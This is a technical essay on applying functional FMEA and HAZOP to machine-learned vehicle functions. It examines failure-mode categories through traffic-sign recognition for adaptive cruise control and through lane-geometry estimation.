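# Functional FMEA of functions implemented by machine learning

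## How functional FMEA works and what it assumes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for identifying, during development, how a product could fail. A team of engineers lists the ways an item can fail, works out the effects of each failure, looks for causes and decides what to do about them. The team records this in a table, usually with one row for each pair of failure and cause. Each row also has ratings for how bad the failure would be, how often it might happen and how likely the developers are to catch it in time.

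The car industry uses FMEA more than any other kind of risk analysis, according to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019), an American trade body. In June 2019, AIAG and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a shared handbook. Until then, they had kept separate regional manuals. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) describes the AIAG-VDA handbook as the industry's common reference. SAE International publishes competing standards. Its vehicle standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), became "stabilized" in June 2026, which means that SAE no longer plans to revise it. *SAE1025 Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), published in January 2026, covers software as well as design and manufacturing.

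A hardware FMEA lists parts, such as valves and connectors. A functional FMEA lists functions, meaning what the system must do, and at first leaves open which part performs each one. Campean and colleagues count this as an advantage because engineers can begin before they have settled on a design. At that level, "detect pedestrians" is the same item whether radar, hand-written rules or a neural network does the detecting. Functional FMEA therefore looks like a natural way to analyse functions implemented by machine learning. Any difficulties should appear later in the row, at the causes, where the analysis has to examine how the function is implemented.

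### From function to action

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) describes the method in seven steps. The team first plans the work and sets its scope. Second, it breaks the system into elements, and third, it assigns functions to each element and links them into a network of dependencies. The team first considers failures in the fourth step, when it assigns possible malfunctions to the functions and links those as well. In the last three steps, it rates the risk, reduces it, and documents the analysis.

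AIAG (2020), in a sheet of corrections to the handbook, recommends describing a function with an action verb followed by a noun, and the function has to be measurable. "Apply brake pressure" meets both conditions. "Ensure safety" has the right grammar but can't be measured. The team then lists the measurable requirements beside the function, such as how much pressure to apply, how accurately and how soon. Campean and colleagues cite a saying among practitioners that failure modes have the same unit as the function. If the requirement is in bars and milliseconds, a failure is some number of bars or milliseconds outside a limit. So a team can't do a sound failure analysis until someone has specified the function in numbers, or at least in categories that two people would apply the same way.

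A failure mode has effects one level up, in the larger system, and causes one level down. Whether an event counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level being analysed. For example, a valve that won't open is a cause to the engineer analysing the brake system, a failure mode to the engineer analysing the valve, and an effect to the engineer analysing the spring inside it. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes the handbook as showing effects, modes and causes cascading from one product level to the next. The method depends on this cascade, which lets each team stop at its own boundary and leave the rest of the analysis to the team below.

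By convention, the analyst records a wrong input as a failure of the preceding function, so "apply brake pressure" has not failed if the request never arrived. A second convention is to name the failure mode without considering its effect. Campean and colleagues warn against grading a delay by the damage it does, because mixing failure modes with effects can bias the judgement of effects. The specification should define beforehand how long a delay must be to count as a failure.

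The team then rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The detection rating concerns the developers' own tests. For example, the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), a bilingual edition of the corrections, gives a detection rating of 7 to a new, unproven test method. The team uses tables in the handbook to convert the three ratings into a high, medium or low priority for action. This replaced the older practice of multiplying the ratings, according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*. If the team takes action, it rates occurrence and detection again.

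The handbook also has a supplement, FMEA for monitoring and system response, that covers faults that occur while customers are driving the car. The team rates how often the fault occurs in operation and how well the vehicle can detect it and respond. The corrected text defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time a malfunction can last before a hazardous event follows if no safety mechanism acts. Monitoring that doesn't finish within this interval is rated 10, the same as no monitoring.

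### Seven ways to fail, or three

To find the failure modes, the team checks each function against a standard list. The list in the AIAG-VDA handbook has seven categories. The table below gives an example of each for a conventional function, "apply brake pressure on request". For illustration, the requirement is that the pressure at the wheel comes within 5 bar of the requested value in no more than 150 milliseconds.

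| Category | What it means | Example for brake pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No function | The function is inoperable or stops suddenly | The pressure stays at zero after a request |
| Partial function | The function performs below its requirement | A request for 100 bar yields 60 |
| Degraded function | Performance falls over time | The highest pressure the system can reach drops from year to year as a seal wears |
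| Intermittent function | The function starts and stops at random | The pressure comes and goes while the request continues |
| Unintended function | The function operates without a command, or at the wrong time | Pressure builds with no request |
| Exceeding function | The function goes above the acceptable threshold | A request for 100 bar yields 140 |
| Delayed function | The function operates after the intended interval | The right pressure arrives after 600 milliseconds |

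The last two categories are new in the 2019 handbook. Campean and colleagues consider "delayed function" the more important addition because it makes engineers write down their timing requirements. The handbook doesn't present the list as complete, and Campean and colleagues want to add "early function" to it. The list is short enough for a team to keep in mind while going through hundreds of functions. Campean and colleagues also mention two longer lists. One, by Thieme and co-authors, has 29 failure modes for software functions. The other, an influential list from computing by Avizienis and co-authors, sorts failures by whether the content or the timing of a service is wrong, with separate entries for halts and erratic behaviour.

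Safety engineers also use an older and cruder scheme with three categories: omission (the output doesn't come when it should), commission (it comes when it shouldn't) and incorrect (it comes when it should but is wrong). In the brake table, "no function" is an omission, "unintended function" is a commission, and partial, degraded and exceeding function are incorrect outputs. Intermittent function is a series of omissions. A delayed output is harder to classify, because it is an omission until it arrives and becomes a commission if it arrives after the need has passed.

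The three failure modes, omission, commission and incorrect output, carry over to perception with almost no effort, which is much of their appeal. A pedestrian detector commits an omission (a false negative) when it misses someone, and a commission (a false positive) when it reports a person where there is only a shadow. If it finds the person but places her two metres too far to the left, the output is incorrect. Analysts can still disagree about how to classify a failure. When a detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, one analyst may record an incorrect output and another may record two rows, an omitted cyclist and an invented pedestrian, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between them.

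### One complete row

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, applied functional FMEA and two other methods to a hydraulic brake system with anti-lock brakes, traction control and stability control. The work, done for the US road safety regulator, produced eight safety goals for the vehicle and 198 functional safety requirements. They grouped most of the requirements by the part that must meet them, such as the control module, the pedal assembly, the brake modulator (the unit of valves and pumps that sets the pressure at each wheel), the pressure sensor or the power supply.

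A single row of such an analysis might look like this. The entries are invented, but of the usual kind.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Apply brake pressure on request |
| Failure mode | No function: the pressure at one wheel stays at zero |
| Effect at the wheel | No braking force |
| Effect on the vehicle | The car needs a longer distance to stop and pulls to one side; possible collision |
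| Cause | Dirt in the fluid jams a valve in the brake modulator |
| Existing prevention | A filter, and a valve design from an earlier model |
| Existing detection | An endurance test on a rig, with clean fluid |
| Ratings | Severity 10, occurrence 4, detection 5 |
| Action | Fit a finer filter; repeat the rig test with dirty fluid |
| Ratings after the action | Severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 3 |

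The severity stays the same, because a collision is as bad as before. The team has made the fault rarer and more likely to be caught in the laboratory.

The same failure mode will fill several more rows. The pressure may also stay at zero because the message with the request got lost on the vehicle's network, or because a false reading from a wheel speed sensor led the anti-lock control to hold the pressure off. Each cause is the failure of a smaller function ("transmit request", "measure wheel speed") that belongs to a part, and each part has a drawing, a supplier and a record of how often the last model broke. An occurrence rating of 4 is a judgement, but it concerns valves of which thousands are already on the road. The search for causes also ends at something an engineer can act on, such as dirt in the fluid, which can be addressed by changing the filter.

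Functional FMEA already has some difficulty with programmed software. VDA, which co-wrote the FMEA handbook, concedes in its 2025 guide that the latest FMEA has "methodological limitations" for software risks. It advises analysing functional processes rather than individual lines of code, and looking for faulty state transitions, incomplete requirements or poor error handling. VDA cautions that the analysis still covers only what the team knows at the time, so it misses risks from states that nobody specified or modelled. The guide counts AI models among the software it covers but contains little about what makes them different.

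### Functions that come from data

A learned function is one that a training procedure has fitted to examples. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to bring its output closer to the marks. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The developers then run the detector on images they held back from training and measure the share of pedestrians it misses and the share of its reports that are false. If both rates are low enough, they accept it.

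The evidence that the function works is a rate over a collection of images, which doesn't guarantee a correct result for any one of them. A detector that finds 99 per cent of pedestrians in testing may meet all its requirements and still miss a particular pedestrian on the road. Developers can also usually trade misses for false alarms. The network gives each candidate a score, and a threshold decides which candidates count as pedestrians, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. For the brake, "no function" and "unintended function" come from separate faults with separate remedies, but for the detector, one threshold affects how often each occurs.

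A programmed pedestrian detector might have one module that finds upright shapes and another that checks whether they move, and an analyst could give each its own row. A trained network has layers of arithmetic, and its developers did not assign a sub-function such as "find legs" to any group of weights. Researchers sometimes find units inside a network that respond to recognisable features, but these discoveries are partial and made after the fact, and the units have no specification to be checked against. Many networks also have no list of sub-functions that, if all of them worked, would add up to detecting a pedestrian.

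### Malfunction and insufficiency

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions can come from random hardware failures or from systematic faults introduced during development, such as programming mistakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise without such faults, for example when a system fails to perceive its surroundings correctly or copes badly with variation in sensor input. ISO adds that these factors matter particularly for functions that use machine learning.

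The second standard's term for the problem is a functional insufficiency, a gap in the specification or in performance that can cause a hazard although nothing is broken. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates it with an object detector. The specification is insufficient if the developers chose a detection range too short for the roads the car will drive on, and the performance is insufficient if the range is adequate but the detector misses too many obstacles within it. An insufficiency can have no effect for a long time, until a triggering condition turns it into a wrong output. A triggering condition is a particular combination of circumstances, such as an unusual-looking obstacle in bad weather. The wrong output may then cause hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as not braking. Whether this leads to harm also depends on the scene, since something has to be in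 the lane and the people involved have to fail to get out of the way.

The function "detect pedestrians" can give no output for different reasons. If the camera's cable comes loose, the control unit can notice the missing signal, store a trouble code and warn the driver, and a mechanic can plug the cable back in. But the detector can also miss a man in a grey coat standing in fog while the camera and computer work and the network does exactly the arithmetic it did when the developers approved it. In that case no part needs replacing, and the detector's output is the same as for an empty road, so the rest of the vehicle has nothing to react to.

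A functional FMEA lists a detection lost to a loose cable and one lost to fog under the same failure mode, "no function" or omission. This is a strength of describing failures by function, since an analyst who has never heard of ISO 21448 will still write the row. The two events differ in the causes column, where "cable loose" is a familiar entry. "Fog" could go there too, and the handbook's parameter diagram, which sketches the function as a black box, includes an entry for noise factors, the outside influences that disturb the output. But fog is not a lower-level failure. An engineer can't repair it, and the obvious remedy of collecting more foggy images and retraining changes all the weights at once, which may improve the detector in fog and make it worse elsewhere.

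Whether an error counts as a malfunction or an insufficiency also depends on the specification. If the requirement is "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", a missed pedestrian deviates from the specification, and one could call the detector faulty under ISO 26262. If the requirement is "detect 99 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres", the same miss may fall within the permitted 1 per cent, in which case the function did not fail. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think insufficient components fall under both standards, but that ISO 26262 does not yet adequately cover insufficiencies in AI components.

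### Four assumptions

The brake example relies on four assumptions that are safe enough there to leave unstated, but each is open to question for a learned function.

1. Someone can judge an output against a specification. For brake pressure a gauge will do. For perception the yardstick is ground truth, the correct answer, which in practice often means what human annotators marked on the image. ISO 26262, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima quote it, defines an error as a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct" value. For a brake these three come to the same thing, but a specification for pedestrians may leave out people who are, in truth, there. Further along the chain the yardstick gets vaguer still. Czarnecki and Kuwajima hold that there is no ground truth for prediction (what will that car do next?) or for planning (what should this one do?). A prediction can at best reflect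 the spread of plausible futures, and a plan can only be better or worse by some policy.

2. A short list covers the ways of being wrong. Brake pressure is a single quantity that changes over time, so an output can be missing, too low, too high, badly timed or unasked for, and there isn't much else. A detector's output is a set of objects, each with a class, a position, a size and a score. It would be surprising if some mistake fitted nowhere on the list, because "incorrect" will take almost anything. The more serious worry is that a category may be so wide that it puts harmless and deadly mistakes in the same row, in which case the list is complete and of little use.

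3. Causes lie in lower-level functions or parts. The cascade from level to level depends on it, and so does the division of labour between a car maker and its suppliers. For a trained network the natural candidates for a cause are the images that were missing from the training data, the marks that annotators got wrong, or the choice of network. None of these is a function that the vehicle performs while driving. An analyst can of course write them in the column anyway, but then has to show that this gap in the data produced that miss, and there is no drawing to follow from one to the other.

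4. Each failure mode has a rate and an effect that engineers can estimate. For software in general VDA reports that no standard failure probabilities exist, unlike for hardware, and that analysts fall back on assumptions and experience. On this count a learned function seems better off than ordinary code, because it arrives with a measured error rate. But the rate belongs to the images in the test, and it may be quite different at night, or in a city where the developers took no pictures. The effect is no easier. Missing a pedestrian on the far pavement costs nothing and missing one in the lane may kill, and both are the same failure mode. The handbook's advice on manufacturing processes, in the errata from the Japanese Standards Association, is to enter the highest severity among those affected. A team that carried this habit over to perception would put a 10 in every row for a missed pedestrian,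 and the severity column would no longer help it decide which row to work on first.

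## Whether the standard failure modes fit traffic-sign recognition

Functional FMEA assumes that a short list of failure modes covers the ways a function can go wrong. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that components built by machine learning have unusual faults but fail in only one way. If so, the assumption would also hold for learned functions.

Researchers had already catalogued faults peculiar to neural networks, but Salay and colleagues think some of these are ordinary software faults. If a neuron randomly changes its connections while the car is driving, the cause is a fault in the software that runs the network, and any program can have such a fault. Other faults are specific to machine learning, such as a poor network layout, a flaw in the learning algorithm or gaps in the training set. But any of these faults can only raise the component's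 error rate, so that it gives an incorrect output for some input, as in most failures of programmed software. Salay and colleagues conclude that the failures of a learned component can be analysed in the same way, using the existing recommendations of ISO 26262. They ask for new tools only for finding faults, for example to trace a wrong classification back to bad training data.

The premise is hard to dispute, at least if a missing or late output counts as incorrect. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an FMEA whose only failure mode is "incorrect output" is of very little use to the team. The AIAG-VDA handbook has seven categories so that engineers ask several different questions about each function. Salay and colleagues give a good reason to think that no mistake of a learned function falls outside such a list, but they don't show that the list separates mistakes that need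 different remedies. They also point out that a learned component's error rate on the road may differ from its measured rate, which affects the occurrence rating but doesn't add a failure mode.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that sorts failures by where they arise: in data, models, tools, organisations, attacks or governance. Its failure modes include wrongly labelled training data, poorly calibrated confidence and changes to a software interface. Under the AIAG-VDA handbook, most of these would be causes, not failure modes. A mislabelled training image and a software timeout could both make the dashboard show the same wrong speed limit. The AI-FMEA list may help a team fill in the causes column, but only once it has a design, since wrong labels can be a cause only if the system is trained on labelled data.

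### A speed limit and a distance

Campean and colleagues kept the handbook's approach and applied its list of failure modes to a feature with a learned component, adaptive cruise control that takes its speed from road signs. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, calls this intelligent adaptive cruise control. Its definition includes systems that adopt a new limit without asking the driver to confirm it.

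A camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers. A learned module, typically a convolutional neural network, detects signs, classifies them and tracks them from one image to the next. It then sends the cruise control the new speed limit and the distance to where that limit begins. The cruise control works out how to use the engine, gearbox and brakes to reach the new speed comfortably. Campean and colleagues worked as if they were a team that hadn't yet chosen a design, so they treated sign recognition as a black box and looked only at its outputs.

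The distance output is continuous, because it can take any value in metres, while the speed limit is categorical, because it can only be one of the limits that exist in the country. Campean and colleagues observe that flows of energy and material, such as brake pressure, usually have continuous values, while information is mostly categorical, at least in the early stages of a design. They also consider processing time, since the module has to finish with one image before the next arrives. They use it to tell whether an output is early or late, and don't count it as an output itself.

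The type of output determines which failure modes apply. "Exceeding function" makes sense for distance, because the module can report the correct limit but overestimate how far away it begins. For the speed limit, Campean and colleagues drop both "exceeding function" and "degraded function". A category can't degrade gradually the way brake pressure can. They argue that if the information has degraded, the value is incorrect, and they record an incorrect value, including one that "exceeds" the correct limit, as "partial function".

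Dropping "degraded function" is reasonable for a single output, but a sign reader produces outputs for years, and the share of wrong ones can rise. The network's weights don't wear out, but lenses get scratched and road authorities change their signs. The Kia owner's manual page *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists signs whose text or picture differs from the standard the system expects as one cause of trouble. A team could record a rising share of errors as "degraded function" if the specification included an error rate, because an error rate is continuous and can get worse over time. Campean and colleagues come close to this when they separate failures that occur in one or a few instances from those that persist across the whole sequence of outputs.

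### Early and late

Campean and colleagues also add an eighth category, "early function". If a car leaving a village reads a 70 mph sign from 150 metres away and applies the limit at once, the value is correct, but the car accelerates while it is still passing the last houses. Under the handbook's list, a team would have to call this an "unintended function". An early distance value is harder to classify, because it could be "intermittent" or "unintended" depending on the previous output. Campean and colleagues argue that a separate category prompts engineers to think about early outputs and makes teams less likely to classify the same event differently.

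They reached this proposal by comparing the handbook's list with the older one in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004). They use the older list's split between content and timing to build a grid for categorical outputs, shown here for a speed limit.

| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct limit | (no failure) | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
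| Wrong limit | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| No limit | No function | No function | No function |

The grid has the merit of covering every combination, but three of its cells offer a choice of two categories, and it leaves out "delayed function", the handbook addition that Campean and colleagues praise most. They would record a correct but late speed limit as "intermittent" if the rest of the system can compensate for the delay, and as "no function" if the delay is significant. Two teams could easily disagree about which applies unless the specification settles it first, as Campean and colleagues recommend.

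Missed signs are also hard to classify, because the failure mode depends on how the function is defined. When a sign reader misses a 30 mph sign, it usually keeps reporting the previous limit. If the function is "report each new sign", the failure is "no function". If it is "give the current speed limit", the cruise control receives 60 instead of 30, and the failure is a wrong value. In The Ojo-Yoshida Report's *BMW Fiasco* (2023), Colin Barnden, an analyst at Semicast Research, describes a long-lasting error of this kind. On a motorway with a 70 mph limit, his car's sign recognition changed to 5 mph and stayed wrong for perhaps 30 miles, until he passed another speed limit sign. The output was wrong for nearly half an hour, though the module may have misread only one sign.

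A sign can also be real and legible but not apply to the road the car is on. Kia's list includes signs on a nearby road, signs between a main road and its exit, and signs attached to another vehicle. If a lorry carries a "60" sticker and the module reports 60, it has read the sign correctly but reported the wrong limit for the road. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how the team worded the function.

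Avizienis et al. classify failures from four viewpoints, and content and timing belong to only one of them. Another is whether the system signals the failure to its users. A car that misreads a sign gives no warning and shows the wrong number as clearly as it would the right one. The seven categories leave out this distinction, and the handbook's supplement on monitoring covers it only through a rating that the team gives later. A third viewpoint is whether all users receive the same wrong output. A dashboard that shows 30 while the cruise control is set to 80 is more confusing than one that shows the same wrong limit the cruise control is using. The fourth is the severity of the consequences, which an FMEA also rates separately.

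A more basic difference from the handbook is that Avizienis et al. define failure against what the system is for, not against its written specification, so a service can comply with its specification and still fail. They accept that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable". This definition seems more accurate for a sign reader, though it doesn't allow the clear-cut measurement on which the handbook relies.

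### The same failure mode with opposite effects

One reason Campean and colleagues give for choosing this feature is that drivers and experts have posted many complaints about it online, and some advise against using it at all. The common complaints are that cars brake dangerously hard after reading a limit as lower than it is, and that they miss speed restrictions and keep driving too fast. As an example, Campean and colleagues cite Business Insider's *Volkswagen's adaptive cruise control system attempted to accelerate one owner's car* (2023), which retells what two owners of a Volkswagen Tiguan told *The Times*. Laurie Kenny was driving along a 30 mph street when his car registered the limit as 100 mph and began to accelerate. Nick Croft's car braked hard on a 60 mph road because it took the limit to be 30, and it accelerated towards 110 mph on a motorway where the limit was 70. Volkswagen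 replied that drivers can switch the system off at any time with a button or the brake pedal, and that the manual warns them that it may not recognise every situation.

Campean and colleagues' grid puts a 30 mph limit read as 100 and a 60 mph limit read as 30 in the same cell, "partial function", as long as both outputs arrive on time. The name doesn't suit either error, since the handbook uses it for a loss of performance and neither error is a partial reading of the sign. More seriously, the two errors have opposite effects. If the module reads 30 as 80, the car speeds up where people may be crossing the road. If it reads 80 as 30, the car brakes hard on a fast road, perhaps with a lorry close behind. The grid still puts the one kind of failure that Salay and colleagues described in a single cell.

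The two errors also call for different actions. Discussing a BMW X5 that had accelerated towards 110 mph on a 30 mph village road in Essex, Phil Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Ojo-Yoshida Report that a car could compare the sign with the national speed limit, the limit on a map, the type of road, the speed of other vehicles and the limit it remembered from its last trip. In his view, the car could have taken the minimum of several sources. That would have helped in the village, but on Barnden's motorway the minimum would have been 5 mph. Taking the minimum protects against limits that are too high but makes the car more likely to act on one that is too low. A team that has both errors in one row could easily adopt the rule without noticing this effect.

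Campean and colleagues treat the speed limit as categorical because only certain values are allowed, but those values are also ordered numbers. The team can still ask whether the reported limit was too high or too low, and could keep "exceeding function" for too high and "partial function" for too low. This solves only part of the problem because it doesn't work for signs in general. For example, a stop sign that the module takes for a "go right" sign is neither too high nor too low.

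Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) ran into this problem in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, which covers all kinds of signs. Their main failure mode is a sign of category A classified as category B, and they had to add a separate severity level for each pair of signs. They gave 30 read as 80 and 80 read as 30 the same top level, which may well be right, but an engineer can't tell from the level alone whether the car will go too fast or too slowly. In their tests, this one failure mode included errors of very different severity. The best of their three networks classified 98.13 per cent of 6,315 images correctly, which leaves about 118 errors. By their ratings, 17 of these could lead to serious accidents, 27 would have minor effects, and the rest, well over half, posed no safety risk.

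Writing down the function did suggest a check that the car makers seem to have missed. Campean and colleagues specify the output as one of the limits available in the jurisdiction. Britain has no limit of 100 or 110 mph, so checking the output against the permitted values would have rejected both, whatever had gone wrong inside the network. Barnden noticed the same thing about the BMW and suggested that the software might not distinguish miles from kilometres per hour. An ordinary functional FMEA can produce this check, although the check wouldn't catch a 30 read as a 60.

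The causes column is less helpful. BMW told the driver that there was "no fault with the car" and that the sensor had picked up writing or numbers at the side of the road. This may be correct in the sense that no part was broken. Koopman replied that any camera-based system for reading speed limits will have a substantial error rate and that the manufacturer knew this. In ISO 21448 terms, the car had a functional insufficiency and the roadside writing was the triggering condition. Listing these as causes would be accurate but would not identify a part for an engineer to change.

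### How well the list worked

Campean and colleagues report that the categories of their extended list "have worked well". Their evidence is one feature, which they chose themselves and analysed with their own list, and they call the validation preliminary. All the complaints from drivers fit somewhere on the list, so its coverage was adequate for this feature. The case study stops before the effects column, so it doesn't show whether the list helps a team decide what to do. Campean and colleagues expect that most of the failure modes they found could have safety or legal consequences. A team would mark those as critical, and if that covers most rows, the marking wouldn't help the team choose where to start.

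They also claim that clearer categories will make FMEAs more consistent, but no second team analysed the feature, so nobody knows whether two groups of engineers would have filled in the same rows. The closest thing to a comparison is the worksheet by Gao and colleagues, who describe their eight failure modes for sign recognition as all the conceivable ones. Three match the handbook: a wrong class, no output and a delay. Under the handbook's rules, hardware failure, security breaches and images designed to deceive the network would count as causes, and a missing camera image would be a failure of the preceding function. The eighth is a late wake-up signal. The worksheet has no entry for a sign reported where there is none, because the networks sort pictures of signs into 43 classes, none of which means "no sign". It has no entry for distance either. The systems differ, so the two lists don't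 prove that analysts would disagree about the same system, but they are a reason not to assume consistency.

The case study contains no error rates. Later road tests provide some, but for complete speed-limit systems, which may combine a camera with map data. Thatcham Research, a British centre for vehicle safety research, tested several cars on UK roads, and IOTA, a British transport organisation, reported the results. The worst car showed the correct limit over 91.3 per cent of the distance driven but in only 74.3 per cent of events. The best car scored 98.39 and 90.3 per cent. A long stretch of motorway adds many miles to the distance-based figure without requiring the car to recognise anything new. A team rating occurrence has to choose between error rates of about 9 and 26 per cent for the worst car. Neither rate separates missed signs from misread ones, which belong in different rows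 of the FMEA.

Euro NCAP (2024), in version 0.9 of its protocol for assisted driving, awards points for both measures and requires more than 80 per cent on each. The worst car would pass on distance and fail on events. The protocol notes that these thresholds assume perfect ground truth, so someone has to establish the correct limit at every point of the route, including roadworks and variable limits. This is laborious but possible for speed limits. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham suggests improving camera recognition, map data and the ways of combining them. A wrong limit may therefore not come from the learned component.

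The last weakness is that Campean and colleagues analyse the two outputs, the speed limit and the distance, separately and treat their failures as independent, reasoning that the distance can be correct even when the limit is wrong. They add that the team should take any correlation into account. But outputs that can fail separately may still tend to fail together. The same module derives both from the same images, and a half-hidden sign or thick fog could spoil both. If the module got each output wrong at 5 per cent of signs and the errors were independent, both would be wrong at one sign in 400. If the same bad conditions caused nearly all the errors, both could be wrong at close to one sign in 20.

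Even when the module reads the speed limit correctly, the effect of a distance error depends on whether the new limit is lower or higher. Suppose the module overestimates the distance to the sign by 100 metres, which is an "exceeding function". If the sign lowers the limit to 30, the car will still be going too fast when it passes the sign, but if the sign raises the limit to 70, the car will only stay slow for another 100 metres. A table that lists the failures of each output separately gives both cases the same entry, so the team will notice the difference only if someone considers the two outputs together.

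## Guide words and wrong values in lane keeping

A car that steers itself along a lane needs to know its distance from each line, its heading relative to the lane, and how sharply the lane bends, both at the car and further ahead. These quantities vary continuously, whereas a sign reader picks one speed limit from a short list. The function "estimate lane geometry" produces them, and in many cars a neural network performs it using camera images. Errors in each quantity can differ in size, direction and duration, but a team doing an FMEA could easily put most of them in one row called "wrong value".

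Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) has a larger vocabulary for such errors. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) traces HAZOP to the chemical company ICI in the early 1970s and gives the example of a valve with too much flow. The valve is the item, flow is the parameter and "too much" is the guide word. A team of specialists from different fields goes through a whole plant, combining each parameter with each guide word on a fixed list ("no", "more", "less", "reverse" and so on). For each combination, called a deviation, they ask whether it could happen and what would follow.

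*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that FMEA looks for failure modes, whereas HAZOP looks for deviations of the main parameters. For a stuck valve, both methods would record much the same event. For a learned function, HAZOP has the same advantage as functional FMEA, in that nobody has to decide whether anything broke. But HAZOP assumes that risk comes from departures from what designers or operators intended, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) states explicitly. HAZOP would therefore find no deviation if a car centres itself perfectly in its lane while a lorry in the next lane hangs over the line.

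### Ten words for a camera

Software engineers adopted HAZOP but shortened its list of guide words, because data passing between two programs has fewer properties than liquid in a pipe. One result was SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method from the 1990s. The shortest list is omission, commission and incorrect output. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, went back to the longer list. They argue that SHARD assumed simple data flows, such as single numbers, while camera images are rich and complex.

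They apply the guide words to the world model, the vehicle's internal description of its surroundings, at the point where the perception software passes it to the decision software. The decision software has nothing to check this description against, so it has to treat it as true. Their reason for a longer list of guide words is convincing for a world model with dozens of objects. It is weaker for lane geometry because, although the images are complex, the output heading is a single number, which is the kind of flow SHARD was meant for.

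Molloy and McDermid started with eleven classical guide words, dropped two and added one.

| Guide word | Meaning for camera perception | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element of the scene | Kept; similar to omission |
| More | Reports more elements than are relevant | Kept; reflections in glass buildings can add objects |
| Less | Reports fewer elements than are relevant | Kept; covers several misses at once |
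| As well as | Reports an element that is not there | Kept, though close to "more" |
| Part of | Misses an element that is there | Kept, though close to "less" |
| Other than, instead | Gives an element the wrong class | Kept; similar to "incorrect" |
| Reverse | Gives a value the wrong sign, such as a pedestrian approaching instead of walking away | New meaning, because a reversed flow from computer to sensor is not relevant |
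| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safe behaviour requires | Kept; how likely it is depends on the physics of the sensor |
| Late | Identifies an object later than safe behaviour requires | Kept, with the same proviso |
| Intermittent | Finds an element in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class | Added |

Molloy and McDermid dropped two guide words, "before" and "after", which concern the order of events. Radar signals can arrive out of order, but the analysis concerns what the world model contains, not the order in which its elements got there.

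Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" because of known malfunctions in which a system identified an object, lost it and identified it again. They admit that this could count as a special case of "no", but think a separate word makes analysts consider it. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, already had rows for functions that work intermittently and for functions that are stuck, such as a driver monitor that always reports the same level of attention. Molloy and McDermid have no guide word for stuck functions. If the estimated curvature froze at its last value just as the road began to bend, an analyst would have to classify the error as "less".

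In a chemical plant, "early" and "late" refer to clock time, but here they refer to what safe behaviour requires, so an analyst must judge the effect before applying them. Campean and colleagues warn against this for delays. Molloy and McDermid illustrate both "late" and "intermittent" with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. For "other than" they use a Tesla that displayed the moon as an amber traffic light, and for "more" an aircraft system that mistook the joints between concrete slabs for painted taxiway lines.

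### Rows from the analysis

Molloy and McDermid applied the guide words to an automated lane keeping system, which controls both steering and speed within a lane. They analysed it feature by feature. For lane centring with a camera, they first described a scenario, including the types of road, the preconditions (the car is on a road with recognised lane markings) and what counts as success. The method then uses a table with nine columns: function, parameter, guide word, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. For lane centring, they filled in all but the last. Unlike an FMEA, the table has no ratings, because the team is expected to have already analysed hazards for the whole vehicle.

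The rows below are shortened from that table. The last column gives the consequence on an A road, a British main road that often has oncoming traffic.

| Parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Effect on the car | Consequence on an A road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | As well as | The system takes another area for road, in addition to the road itself | May drive on that area | Drives on the verge or in a bus or cycle lane; possible collision |
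| Lane markings | Less | The system recognises fewer markings than there are | May follow a path that is not the lane | Drives across oncoming lanes; possible collision |
| Heading | Other than | The reported heading differs from the true one | Does not point along the lane | Drives across oncoming lanes or leaves the road; possible collision |
| Curvature ahead | More | The reported bend is sharper than the real one | Slows down more than necessary | Traffic builds up and drivers overtake in frustration |
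| Curvature ahead | Less | The reported bend is gentler than the real one | Enters the bend too fast | Drives across oncoming lanes or leaves the road; possible collision |

The two rows for curvature improve on the analysis of speed limits, which put limits that were too high and too low in the same cell. Here "more" and "less" separate opposite errors, and the rows show that underestimating a bend is worse than overestimating it. This use doesn't match the definitions, in which "more" and "less" refer to the number of elements in the scene. For curvature, Molloy and McDermid have returned, without saying so, to the meaning the words have for flow in a pipe.

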